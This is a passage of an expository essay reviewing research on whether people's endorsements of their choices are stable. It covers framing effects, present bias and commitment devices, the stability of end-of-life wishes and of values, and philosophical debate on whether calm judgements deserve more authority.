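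Benjamin and colleagues regard the revised answers as a better measure of the preferences that should guide advice. That is plausible if the first answers were slips. But the procedure identified conflicts by checking choices against particular axioms, so any push it gave people would be towards those axioms. Someone sympathetic to Allais could design a survey that showed the same students which of their choices ignored the value of certainty, and it might move some of them the other way. Slovic and Tversky's method was fairer in this respect, because it gave people on both sides an argument against their own position.

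### Does it matter where reflection starts?

Slovic and Tversky's participants mostly kept their choices, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's often changed them. Slovic and Tversky started with people's choices, while Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked people whether they endorsed rules for choosing. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes between showing people that their choices break a rule they have already endorsed in the abstract and confronting them directly with their choices. People may be more inclined to defend whichever they started with, the rule or the choice. But the two experiments also differed in their problems, payments and explanations, so comparing them cannot show whether the starting point was responsible.

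Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, provide a better test because they compared similar people who saw moral problems with different wording or in a different order. They gave professional philosophers and other academics a version of the disease problem and several versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether it is acceptable to kill one person to stop a runaway trolley from killing five. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to use the time to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it.

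The philosophers' answers depended on wording and order as much as the other academics' did. The delay did not reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already knew about framing effects, had a stable opinion on the issue or were experts on it. One would expect these people to have the most settled views. The delay was short, though, so longer reflection or a good argument with a colleague might still have helped.

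An earlier experiment by the same researchers shows how reflection can spread the influence of a starting point to other judgements. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they showed philosophers a series of moral cases in different orders and then asked whether they endorsed related general principles. The order affected their answers about the principles as well as the cases. One explanation is that the philosophers tried to be consistent. Someone who has just judged two cases alike will be reluctant to accept a principle that distinguishes them, so if the order influenced her judgements, it will also influence the principle she accepts. Her views may then be consistent with each other and still depend on the order in which she saw the cases.

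Some kinds of reflection seem to move people further from what they really care about, so more reflection might not shrink these differences. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, let students choose a poster to take home. Students who first had to write down why they liked or disliked each poster were more likely than the others to choose a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting. A few weeks later, they were also less satisfied with their choice.

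Wilson and colleagues propose that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adopt the preference those reasons support. It may be easier to say why a joke is funny than why a painting is pleasant to live with. The people who defended reversed moral opinions also seem to have found reasons easily, so how easily a reason comes to mind is a poor guide to its importance.

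A poster is a minor purchase, and being satisfied with one is much less than endorsing a way of living. The students also had to list their reasons all at once, before they had lived with any of the posters. Someone who hung one on her wall for a week and then considered whether she still liked it would also be reflecting, with better evidence.

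## How do endorsements change as time passes?

People's endorsements can change over time because they get better evidence, which generally improves their judgment. But people also abandon plans when the time comes to carry them out, give different answers from one day to the next for no obvious reason, and can change their values over decades, so their later endorsements aren't necessarily better than their earlier ones.

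Most of what people endorse seems fairly stable. Much of the change that researchers record over days and months may be noise, and the importance people attach to their values changes slowly, especially after early adulthood. Changes at the moment of choice are the hardest to interpret, because researchers record what people do in experiments and seldom ask them what they think is best.

### As the moment of choice arrives

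The office workers who asked for fruit and then took chocolate a week later showed present bias. Economists usually model this extra weight on the immediate with two numbers. The first, δ, is slightly less than 1 and represents ordinary impatience, with each day of delay multiplying the value of something by δ. The second, β, further reduces the value of everything that isn't happening now by the same proportion. Something that happens today has a weight of 1, something tomorrow βδ, and something the day after βδ².

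Suppose a cigarette on Monday would give the smoker 10 units of pleasure that day and 12 units of coughing and regret on Tuesday, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95.

| When she decides | Pleasure on Monday | Cost on Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 0.665 × 10 = 6.65 | 0.632 × 12 = 7.58 | −0.93 |
| Monday | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.665 × 12 = 7.98 | +2.02 |

On Sunday she plans not to smoke, and on Monday she smokes. She has learned nothing in between, and in the model she can change her mind without having a craving. On Sunday, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so β reduces the weight of both by the same factor. On Monday the pleasure is immediate, so β reduces only the weight of the harm.

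More generally, let *P* be the pleasure and *C* the cost. On Sunday she plans to smoke only if *P* is greater than δ*C*, but on Monday she smokes if *P* is greater than βδ*C*. If *C* is 12, she breaks her plan whenever *P* is between 7.98 and 11.4. If β were 1, the two thresholds would be the same and she would never reverse her plan, however impatient she was.

In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger looked for reversals like this in choices about money and work. People were almost consistent over time when choosing between payments, but showed considerably more present bias when scheduling tasks. Money may be a poor test because people need not spend it the day they receive it, whereas the effort of a task comes when they do it.

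Some experiments may also understate present bias by making the consequences of a choice uncertain. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing either two days ahead or when the work was about to start. Their present bias was far greater when they knew their choice would take effect.

### Paying to restrict a later choice

The model describes how people weigh things when they choose, but not which of their plans they endorse. One clue is whether they will pay in advance to make a later choice harder, which economists call demand for commitment. In *Working over Time*, people with more present bias about work were more likely to want a binding commitment, but few would pay for it. *Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach, 2019) reports that 59 per cent accepted the commitment when it was free, and only 9 per cent when it cost 25 cents. Some of those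 who accepted it for free may not have minded either way.

Schilbach found much stronger demand among 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who typically drank every day. For three weeks, the drivers visited a study office daily and took a breathalyser test. He let some of them choose how he would pay them for the next six days. One option paid 120 rupees (about $2) on days when a driver arrived sober and 60 rupees on other days. The other paid a fixed amount however much he had drunk.

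About half of the drivers chose the sobriety incentive over a fixed 120 rupees, although the incentive never paid more than that. About a third chose it over a fixed 150 rupees, which meant giving up 30 rupees a day, a tenth of their usual earnings, even if they arrived sober every time.

The drivers could choose again over the following two weeks, and the proportion choosing the incentive, if anything, rose slightly. At the end of the study, 31 per cent of drivers who had received only fixed payments preferred the incentive to 150 rupees. Drivers who had already had the incentive, or the option of choosing it, were about 14 percentage points more likely to prefer it. If drivers had come to regret binding themselves, we would expect demand to have fallen.

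This is good evidence that many drivers endorsed being sober during the day, and weaker evidence that they wanted to drink less overall. The incentive made them a third more likely to arrive sober, but they drank later in the day instead, so their total drinking hardly changed.

The drivers were also always choosing for future days. A man who wanted a drink at noon on Wednesday might have thought the incentive foolish then and approved of it again by the weekend. In the model, the smoker would pay on Sunday to keep cigarettes out of reach on Monday simply because of how she weighs pleasure against harm on Sunday. Like people who support self-binding directives while they are well, she opposes a later choice in advance. Her willingness to pay shows how strongly she opposes that choice on Sunday, but not what she will think best on Monday.

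Drivers who were sober when they chose were more likely to prefer the incentive. Alcohol may have changed their judgement, but men who usually arrived sober also gave up less by choosing it. Schilbach found that the incentives raised savings by half without a measurable change in earnings, and suggested that alcohol may cause present bias. If so, a person's state and the nearness of a temptation could reinforce each other.

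People who turn down a commitment contract may still endorse the plan it would hold them to. In one of the earlier studies Schilbach compares, only 11 per cent of smokers in the Philippines took up a contract to help them quit. A smoker might refuse such a contract because she overestimates her willpower, cannot afford to lose the money, or wants to allow for a terrible day.

People may also doubt that the commitment would help. A 2002 paper by Ariely and Wertenbroch proposed binding deadlines as a remedy for procrastination. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) repeated the 2002 paper's second experiment with adult participants and did not reproduce the results. This weakens the case that deadlines help people carry out the plans they endorse, although someone can sincerely want a deadline that turns out not to work.

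### Judging the same case on different days

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested whether judgements change over a few days by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. This choice, like the one between programmes in the disease problem, comes fairly close to measuring endorsement.

The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, including 132 who completed five. The sessions were about two days apart and took 22 minutes on average. In each one, participants made 60 comparisons between patients who differed on up to eight features, such as number of dependants, years of life they would gain, time spent waiting and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order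 of the features and swapped the patients' positions to make people less likely to remember their earlier answers.

They measured response stability as

response stability = times a person gave her more frequent answer / times she saw the case.

Someone who saw a case ten times and favoured the same patient eight times would have a response stability of 0.8, or an instability of 20 per cent. Average instability ranged from about 6 to 20 per cent across the six cases. It was lowest for the two cases where nearly all the features favoured one patient, and higher where the features were evenly divided.

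A person who answered by tossing a coin would average less than 50 per cent on this measure, because one answer would usually come up more often by chance. Her expected instability would be about 38 per cent if she saw the case ten times and 34 per cent if she saw it six times. An instability of 20 per cent is therefore roughly halfway between perfect consistency and answering at random.

People's answers were less stable on cases that were hard for them, as estimated from the weight they gave each feature in their other answers. Their answers were also less stable if they took more features into account, and slightly less stable if they took longer to answer. People may take longer when they are already torn, so this does not show that thinking longer makes their judgements less stable. Individuals also wavered most on the cases where participants disagreed with one another. Boerstler and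 colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 in smaller studies of kidney allocation, with fewer than 50 participants.

Response stability counts a change of mind within one 22-minute session the same as a change between sessions a week apart, so it cannot separate a lasting change from noise in a person's answers on a single day.

Keswani and colleagues also measured whether people seemed to change the rule behind their answers. They fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session, which estimated how much weight she gave to each feature. They then used the models from two sessions to predict her answers to 10,000 random comparisons. If *p* is the proportion of predictions on which the models agree and *q* is the proportion expected by chance, then

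model stability = (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

If the models agree on 80 per cent of comparisons and chance would produce 50 per cent agreement, model stability is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions increased (correlation −0.12). Sixty answers are too few to estimate eight weights precisely, so the models would have disagreed somewhat even if a person had followed the same rule throughout.

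The researchers divided participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups:

| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Used few features at first, then relied even more on the most important |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Used more features at first, then narrowed them down |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
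| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing how much each one counted |

Unstable answers were harder for AI models to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's choices and tested it on choices it had not seen. On average, it made 16 more mistakes per 100 predictions for people who were less stable on both measures than for people who were more stable on both. The researchers also trained a single language model, GPT-2, on answers from all the participants. The difference between the groups was then only 5 mistakes per 100 predictions, but GPT-2 made more mistakes in every group.

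For the least stable group, predictions also tended to get worse over time. The researchers trained networks on one session and tested them on later ones, and errors rose significantly in three of the four tests. Constant noise would make predictions less accurate from the start, but not steadily worse. Something about these people probably did change, though it may only have been their patience with the survey.

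The participants who came to rely on fewer features raise the same difficulty. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have become tired and stopped reading most of the information. Their later answers are the better guide to what they endorse in the first case, and their earlier answers are better in the second. Both explanations predict the same choices, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

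The timing of the change could help a little in identifying its cause. If tiredness during a session caused it, people should use more features again at the start of the next session, two days later. But boredom with the whole study could last from one session to the next, just as learning would.

### Wishes about treatment at the end of life

Seriously ill people often record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide, so doctors need to know how long those wishes last. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) reviewed 24 studies of this in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*. In 17 of them, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were more stable among people who had discussed their future care, and wishes to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive one.

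A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), seems to contradict this. It covered 25 studies published since 2014, with 5,711 patients in total. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their wishes. But the review counted patients as unstable if they changed even once, and used the highest figure when a study gave several. The proportion of patients who changed rose by about 7 percentage points with each additional interview.

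Noise could explain that increase. Suppose that no patient ever changes her mind, but each patient gives the wrong answer one time in ten. After two interviews, the proportion who seem to have changed is

1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 18 per cent.

After seven interviews, the largest number in the review, it is

1 − (0.9⁷ + 0.1⁷) = 52 per cent.

If one answer in ten is an error, 82 per cent of patients give the same answer in any two interviews, yet more than half have "changed" by the seventh. The proportion who have "changed" rises by 34 points over five additional interviews, almost exactly as fast as Murali and colleagues found. The error rate is only an illustration, but the example shows that the two reviews could be describing equally steady patients.

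Murali and colleagues found no clear sign that patients changed their wishes more often when more time passed between interviews. We would expect that pattern if wishes drifted steadily, but the review had only 15 good-quality studies to compare.

Noise is unlikely to explain all of these changes. Murali and colleagues also found that patients' wishes changed with their health, their emotions and their understanding of their illness. In one study, patients with an inaccurate idea of their prognosis were more likely to shift towards wanting aggressive care. In another, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to start putting quality of life ahead of living longer.

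Some of these changes look like learning. *Treatment goals and changes over time in older patients with non-curable cancer* describes 29 patients. Twelve of the 14 in the late phase of their disease changed their main goal, compared with 4 of the 15 in the early phase. The changes seemed to follow new symptoms and events such as the death of a close relative. Patients whose symptoms stayed the same, or who had no side effects from treatment, were the most likely to keep their goals.

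The evidence is mixed on whether people's general aims last longer than their choices about particular treatments. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* gives some support to the idea that they do. Over 24 weeks, most of the frail older people studied consistently thought it important to be comfortable, to remain independent and to support those close to them. But few people would ever reject comfort as an aim, whereas choosing between comfort and a longer life forces them to give something up. And Murali and colleagues found no difference between how often patients changed their overall goals and their wishes about specific care.

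### Values over decades

Psychologists who study values ask people how important various guiding principles are in their lives, such as security, freedom, power or caring for others. That is close to asking what they endorse, although two people who value security equally may still disagree about what to do.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. They measured nine values seven times and compared each person's ranking of the values at the beginning and the end. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.61, where 1 means the order was the same and 0 means the orders were unrelated. It was lowest for millennials, the youngest generation, at 0.48, and highest for baby boomers, at 0.64.

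The researchers also checked, for each value separately, whether people kept their rank relative to one another. The correlation for security, for example, would be high if the people who cared most about it in 2008 still cared most about it in 2020. The average correlation across the nine values was only 0.44 over the 12 years, but it was already as low as 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were two years apart on average. If real change explained most of the low two-year correlation, the correlation should have fallen much further over the following decade.

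A rough calculation separates noise in people's answers from real change in their values. Suppose people's values hardly change in two years, so the two-year correlation of 0.53 is below 1 mainly because of noise. The correlation between their true values in 2008 and 2020 would then be about 0.44/0.53, or 0.83. Some real change must have happened within two years, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. Even so, a person's values in 2008 would be a good guide to her values 12 years later.

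The changes were mostly among the young. As millennials grew older, they cared less about power and excitement and more about security and making their own decisions. The oldest generation hardly changed. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) similarly found that Germans' values kept developing in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, the German data cover 18 years for a group of peace activists and 26 years for a representative sample. Few other studies have followed adults' values for more than three years.

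### Do people foresee how much they will change?

Even slow changes can cause trouble if people do not expect them. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argued that people of all ages think they have changed a lot in the past but will change little in the future. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. "Reporters" described themselves now and ten years earlier, while "predictors" described themselves now and as they expected to be in ten years. They compared predictors of one age with reporters ten years older, so both groups were describing the same decade of life.

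People predicting how much they would change expected less change in their personality, values and tastes than other people remembered having gone through. The study of values had 2,717 participants and found a larger gap than the studies of personality and tastes. The gap was smaller among older people but did not disappear. In another experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago play in the coming week.

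Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that the researchers had not followed anyone over time to see how much they actually changed. Participants who described their past may have exaggerated how different they used to be. The concert experiment has a similar weakness, because a band that someone loved ten years ago may have made bad albums since.

Jarrett also pointed out that people may expect to change without knowing the direction. Suppose a woman rates security at 4 out of 7 and thinks she is equally likely to rate it at 3 or 5 in ten years. Her best guess is 4, so Quoidbach and colleagues would record a prediction of no change, even though she is certain that her rating will change by one point. Someone reporting on the past ten years, whose rating had moved to 4 from 3 or 5, would know the direction and report a change of one point. People would then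 predict less change than others reported, even though nobody was under an illusion.

To address this objection, Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". Again, people expected less change than others remembered. This reasonably answers the objection for change in general, but the researchers did not repeat the check for values.

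They also compared their results with a survey that had measured 3,808 Americans' personalities twice, about ten years apart. The intraclass correlation between the survey's two measurements was 0.52. Among their own participants, it was 0.51 between current and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between current and predicted ones. They concluded that people remember change fairly accurately and underestimate future change. But the American survey used a different questionnaire, and some of the apparent change between its two measurements will be noise. People who describe their present and future selves in one sitting have no reason to predict that noise.

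Later research followed the same people over time, but researchers disagreed about what it showed. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, compared Americans' predictions of their life satisfaction with their later ratings, and concluded that most people were accurate or expected too much change. In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020), Quoidbach and colleagues analysed the same data and concluded that people expect too little change. Harris and Busseri (2020) traced the disagreement to whether researchers count the direction of change or only its size. If everyone predicts no change, and half of them then rise by two points while the other half fall by two, the predictions are right on average even though each person is wrong by two points.

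For someone recording her wishes for the future, the size of prediction errors matters more than their direction, because she can be badly wrong about herself even if people are right on average. But measuring only size also counts random variation in her answers as change she failed to foresee.

The illusion may not be universal either. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports that British participants expected less change than they remembered, including in their values, but Chinese participants expected about as much as they remembered. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, provide firmer evidence that people underestimate how much personality changes. They asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, then compared the answers with surveys that had followed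 166,971 people. The Americans thought personality changed less than almost all the other characteristics, but in the surveys it changed as much as many of them and often more. However, the Americans were judging people in general, and they seemed to make this mistake only about personality.

The table lists the main results on change over time. Its rows use different measures, so we cannot compare them to tell whether people change more in a week than in a decade. For example, a patient counts as unstable if she changes one answer across several interviews, while a correlation can stay high even if everyone's values move in the same direction. The snack result also concerns what people wanted, while the others come closer to what people endorse.

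| Span | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One week, ending at the moment of choice | Office workers who asked for fruit but took an unhealthy snack (Read and van Leeuwen) | 62–82% |
| About 4 to 8 days | Answers to a repeated kidney case that differed from the person's usual answer (Keswani and colleagues) | 6–20% on average, depending on the case |
| Varied between studies | End-of-life preferences that stayed the same (Auriemma and colleagues) | More than 70% in 17 of 24 studies |
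| Up to 6 years | Seriously ill patients who changed their wishes at least once (Murali and colleagues) | At least half in 10 of 25 studies |
| 12 years | Correlation between a person's earlier and later rankings of nine values (Leijen and colleagues) | 0.61 on average |
| 12 years | Correlation between people's earlier and later ratings of a single value (Leijen and colleagues) | 0.44 on average, compared with 0.53 over about 2 years |

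## Does the calm state deserve more authority?

When someone approves of a thing in one state and disapproves of it in another, other people usually side with the calm state. They keep the car keys from a drunk friend. If they find a man freezing to death in the woods, too drowsy to feel the cold, they ignore his order to leave him alone. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling thought such cases were easy to decide, but he became less sure about others the longer he considered them.

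Calmness probably isn't why the easy cases are easy. The freezing man is wrong because he doesn't realise that he is dying, and if anything he is too calm. A calm endorsement deserves more authority if the person understands the consequences of her choice better when calm. She often does, but perhaps not when the main consequence is a pain she has never felt.

### The argument for calm

The common view rests on an argument like this:

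1. Strong feelings narrow people's attention, distort their forecasts and soon pass.
2. Calm people attend to more of what matters, forecast better and reach views that last.
3. When a person's endorsements conflict, the one that she formed with wider attention and better forecasts, and that lasts longer, has more authority.
4. So a calm endorsement should prevail over one made in a hot state.

Craving narrows attention, and it usually fades. But a calm person can have blind spots too, so the calm state deserves more authority only if those blind spots matter less than the ones craving causes.

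### Who forecasts better?

Hungry and full people were almost equally wrong about how much they would value a snack in the other state, so being calm does not generally make people better at predicting their preferences. In Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022), Loewenstein even says that people make their worst mistakes in a cold state, because of the empathy gap.

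Errors of equal size can lead to different mistakes. Suppose a cigarette is worth 10 units to a smoker while she craves it, but would be worth only 2 if she were calm. Smoking it harms her by *C* units the next day, when she is calm again, and during a craving she would care only half as much about such harm. Suppose also that her projection bias, α, is 0.4 in both directions, which is close to the estimates for drugs and snacks.

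| Who judges | Value of the cigarette | Cost | Approves if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smoker when calm | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 | *C* | 6.8 |
| The smoker when craving | 10 | 0.6*C* + 0.4 × 0.5*C* = 0.8*C* | 12.5 |
| Someone who forecasts perfectly | 10 | *C* | 10 |

The calm smoker is wrong to reject the cigarette if its harm is 8, and the craving smoker is wrong to approve it if the harm is 11. Real cigarettes are probably closer to the second case, because the relief lasts minutes and the harm can last for years. Pain relief in labour is harder to classify, because much of what is at stake happens during labour itself. People generally know most about the consequences they will experience in their current state.

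The example also assumes that we can measure relief during a craving and the next day's regret on a single scale, which Schelling came to doubt.

### A wide view or a safe distance?

Schelling's doubts began with a scene in an early film of *Moby Dick*. Sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith presses a red-hot iron to the stump of his leg. Ahab begs them not to do it, but afterwards he seems to bear them no grudge. Schelling points out that until the iron touched him, Ahab knew exactly what was happening and what an untreated wound would do. Nobody could dismiss his plea by saying he had lost sight of the consequences.

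Schelling at first thought that the sailors were obviously right, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked them later. Then he wondered whether his thanks would prove anything, since if they had hurt someone else to save his life, his gratitude would not have shown that they were right to do it. He also noticed that it was easy to be fearless when nobody was about to burn him. He imagined recovering, thanking the people who had held him down, and then hearing that his other leg was infected and needed the same treatment. He asked himself whether he would then take back his thanks, for fear that they would do it again.

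He concluded that he could not tell whether an hour of extreme pain was more than life was worth, any more than he could weigh one person's pain against another person's life. He had taken the side of the Ahab who wanted to live, and had done so while comfortable himself. He says something similar about people who set an alarm and then refuse to get up. He feels sure that they appreciate, when they set it, how unpleasant getting up will be, but he admits that "I write only when I am awake".

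So what looks like wide attention in a calm person may partly be distance from suffering that a later self will go through. The sailors may still have been right not to stop, but a calm judge is not impartial. The story of the second leg suggests that a fairer judge would be someone calm who remembers the pain and is about to face it again. Women who have given birth before come close to this, but in the childbirth study they also changed their minds during labour.

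Few people in a hot state see their situation as clearly as Ahab did. Schelling compares a half-awake person to someone whose map of preferences is partly in the dark, and an elated person to someone whose map is too brightly lit in places. Both overlook things they consider important, which is a much better reason to overrule them than the strength of their feelings.

### What calm can hide

A woman might feel afraid whenever she hears her husband's car, but tell herself in calmer moments that he is a kind man. Her fear may be a response to something in how he treats her that she has learned to ignore. Grief may show a man how much he loved a brother he had stopped calling. Feelings like these draw people's attention to reasons they may overlook when they are calm.

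Feelings can also mislead, as when a jealous man treats his partner's late train as evidence of an affair. The woman can't tell if her fear about her husband is justified by checking whether it persists when she is calm, because she may be deceiving herself then. She would do better to consider what he has done.

Cowen (1991) argues in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation* that the rule-making part of a person can be too strong. His extreme example is Immanuel Kant, who timed his meals and walks to the minute and took care not to sweat while walking. Cowen also cites Robert Merton's study of American radio appeals during the Second World War. Some listeners telephoned at once to buy war bonds because they wanted to commit before their inhibitions returned.

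These listeners made commitments to stop themselves from acting on later caution, much as the rickshaw drivers in Chennai made commitments to stop themselves from drinking. People in either state can use a commitment to block what they would want in the other, so making one does not show that a person was calm.

Schelling's hardest case is a patient who pleads at night for an end to an unbearable life, and at midday is relieved that nobody took the plea seriously. The night may make everything look worse than it is, or the patient may be in agony every night and forget it by noon. Schelling suspected that looking for the real self was a mistake: "Both selves can be authentic." The problem would then be how to treat both fairly.

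He also found that people's opinions depended on how he described the conflict. When he presented it as a wish to live against a wish to die, people sided with the wish to live. But one can also describe such a patient as wanting death and dreading the act of dying, which makes the case look more like Ahab's. Even calm observers, then, are open to framing effects. Whichever description is right, a mistaken death can't be undone, which is a reason to delay whether or not the calm state is wiser.

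### Regret as a test

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), defends sticking to a plan without assuming that calm people forecast better. He imagines a diner who likes to work in the evening and so has a rule of drinking only one glass of wine. Halfway through dinner, she comes to value a second glass more than refraining, just this once, though she still thinks one glass is the better general pattern.

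Bratman's first argument is that a person's own standpoint consists largely of the attitudes that organise their thought and action over time. Her rule does this every evening, whereas her ranking of the second glass guides only her present reasoning, so the rule has the better claim to represent her standpoint. This would explain why it matters that hot states pass quickly. But the same argument favours any lasting policy, such as a man's policy of never taking a day off, over a brief change of heart.

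Bratman's second argument is that a present judgment should not override an earlier plan when someone knows she would regret following that judgment. He accepts that it normally should, since otherwise people would be worshipping their own policies. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) give the condition for the exception: she would be glad at the end of the plan if she had stuck to it, and would regret it if she had not. A planner normally identifies with how she will see things later, so knowing that she would regret it undermines her judgment at the table.

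The condition works well for the wine, because the diner will know by morning whether she is glad. It is harder to apply to Ahab's case, because if the sailors had left him alone and he had died, he could not have regretted it later.

Regret also changes with time. *Repenting Hyperopia* (Kivetz and Keinan, 2006) found that guilt about indulgence fades, while the feeling of having missed out persists or even grows. Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* (2009) reports that college students said they had spent too much of a recent winter break relaxing, but too much of the previous year's break studying and working. The legal article *Anti-Anti-Anti-Paternalism* (2007) uses this research to argue that regret cannot justify favouring the future, since what people say they wanted depends on when someone asks them.

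That conclusion is too strong for cigarettes, because few people are likely to look back and wish they had smoked more. It is more convincing for work and leisure, where both options are reasonable. Guilt the morning after is also a strong feeling, and it may affect a person's judgment as much as the temptation did, so regret is better evidence if it lasts for years.

*Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) offers a counterexample to Bratman's account and revises the condition to depend on self-trust. Someone looking back would then ask whether she was right to trust the self who made the plan. Bratman's account allows for this, because it gives an earlier plan the benefit of the doubt only if the person does not distrust how she made it. A smoker who made her plan before she had ever felt withdrawal has some reason to distrust how she made it.

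### Criticism of the long-run self

Some economists recommend "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, because they think nudges make people better off by their own standards. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, objects that these economists assume each person has an inner rational agent with stable preferences, and that only temptation and inattention get in its way. He argues that psychology doesn't support this assumption of an inner agent.

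Sugden accepts that people sometimes do things they wish they weren't doing. The economist Richard Thaler once took away a bowl of cashew nuts that his dinner guests could not stop eating, and they thanked him. But Sugden doubts that most unhealthy choices are like this. He imagines asking Jane, an overweight woman who knows what dieticians advise, why she usually chooses cake in a cafeteria. She might say that she can't resist it, but he thinks she is more likely to say that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her, or that her grandparents were fat and lived a long time. Or she might say that she has resolved not to eat cake often, but doesn't believe in being obsessive about her resolutions.

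Sugden collected no answers, so we don't know how common each would be. Some of Jane's reasons are also poor, and better information might change them. Still, if she calmly approves of breaking her resolutions now and then, a designer who hides the cake cannot claim to be enforcing her calm judgment. People who argue that the calm state deserves more authority often assume that a calm person will favor restraint.

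Other critics point out that making someone consistent does not require favoring her more patient side. In the earlier model of present bias, the smoker's threshold for accepting a cigarette was 11.4 units of pleasure on Sunday and 7.98 on Monday. She would be consistent if she used either threshold, or any number in between, on both days, so we need some further reason to prefer Sunday's.

Le Grand (2018), in *Future Imperfect*, argues that whether a government should interfere with a person's present choice depends on the size of the consequences. An 18-year-old can hardly imagine being 65 with a life-threatening disease, so she will probably underestimate how bad it would be. A government can reasonably discourage her from smoking if the expected harm to her later life is greater than her pleasure now. It should leave her alone if stopping her would do more harm than good over her lifetime.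 Le Grand also imagines her bargaining with her older self, who would have to pay her to give up cigarettes, perhaps through government borrowing that she repays in later taxes.

This is a good reply in the case of smoking, where the harm is large and well documented. But it gives authority to whichever choice does more good over a lifetime, not to the calm state as such. It also relies on comparing benefits and harms at different times, which Schelling found impossible in Ahab's case.

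Sometimes no such comparison is necessary, because the calm plan suits the tempted person too. In *Commitment and Welfare*, Caliendo and Findley (2014) found that a plan that is best for a person's first self also meets a standard of fairness to her later selves if she faces enough decisions, in some cases as few as three.

The smoker's numbers show how repetition could make the difference. On Monday, with a cigarette in reach, smoking it is worth 2.02 units to her. But from where she stands on Monday, Tuesday's cigarette is worth −0.93, Wednesday's −0.88 and Thursday's −0.84. If she has to choose between smoking on all four days and on none, smoking comes to

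2.02 − 0.93 − 0.88 − 0.84 = −0.63.

She therefore does better under a rule against smoking, even by the standards she has while tempted. She gains still more on the later days, because she also avoids the harm from the previous day's cigarette. She would like the rule even better if it began tomorrow, which is why "just this once" is so hard to resist. Ahab's case is different because he bears all the pain at once and only his later selves benefit.

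Sugden's critics disagree about how much of the standard approach to keep. Thoma (2020) argues that one method of measuring welfare from people's choices, developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, survives his criticism once we rethink its foundations. *Banishing the Inner Econ and Justifying Paternalistic Nudges* abandons the idea of an inner agent altogether and defends nudges by a standard other than people's corrected preferences.

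### Observers and the "true self"

People who feel sure which state shows someone's real self may be relying on their own values. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behavior they considered morally good than in behavior they considered bad. In a second experiment, observers' own moral values influenced what they thought another person's true self was.

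Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025), repeated both experiments with 803 Americans. Participants read about someone very different from themselves whose behavior had changed, and judged whether the change reflected the person's true self. As in the original experiments, they attributed changes for the better to the true self more than changes for the worse. When they had to choose between the true self and a more superficial one, whether the change was for better or worse explained 20 per cent of the variation left after allowing for other factors, compared with 39 per cent in the original.

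Liberals and conservatives were also each more likely than the other group to see the true self in a move towards their own side's values. This effect was much larger than before, at 35 per cent instead of 4. Lee and Feldman had changed the answer scale and the political categories, which may explain part of the difference.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe also asked about a man who was attracted to men but believed that homosexuality was wrong. Liberals were more likely to see the desire as his true self, and conservatives the belief. The man resembles Frankfurt's description of someone with a desire he disapproves of, but observers did not consistently see the disapproval as his true self.

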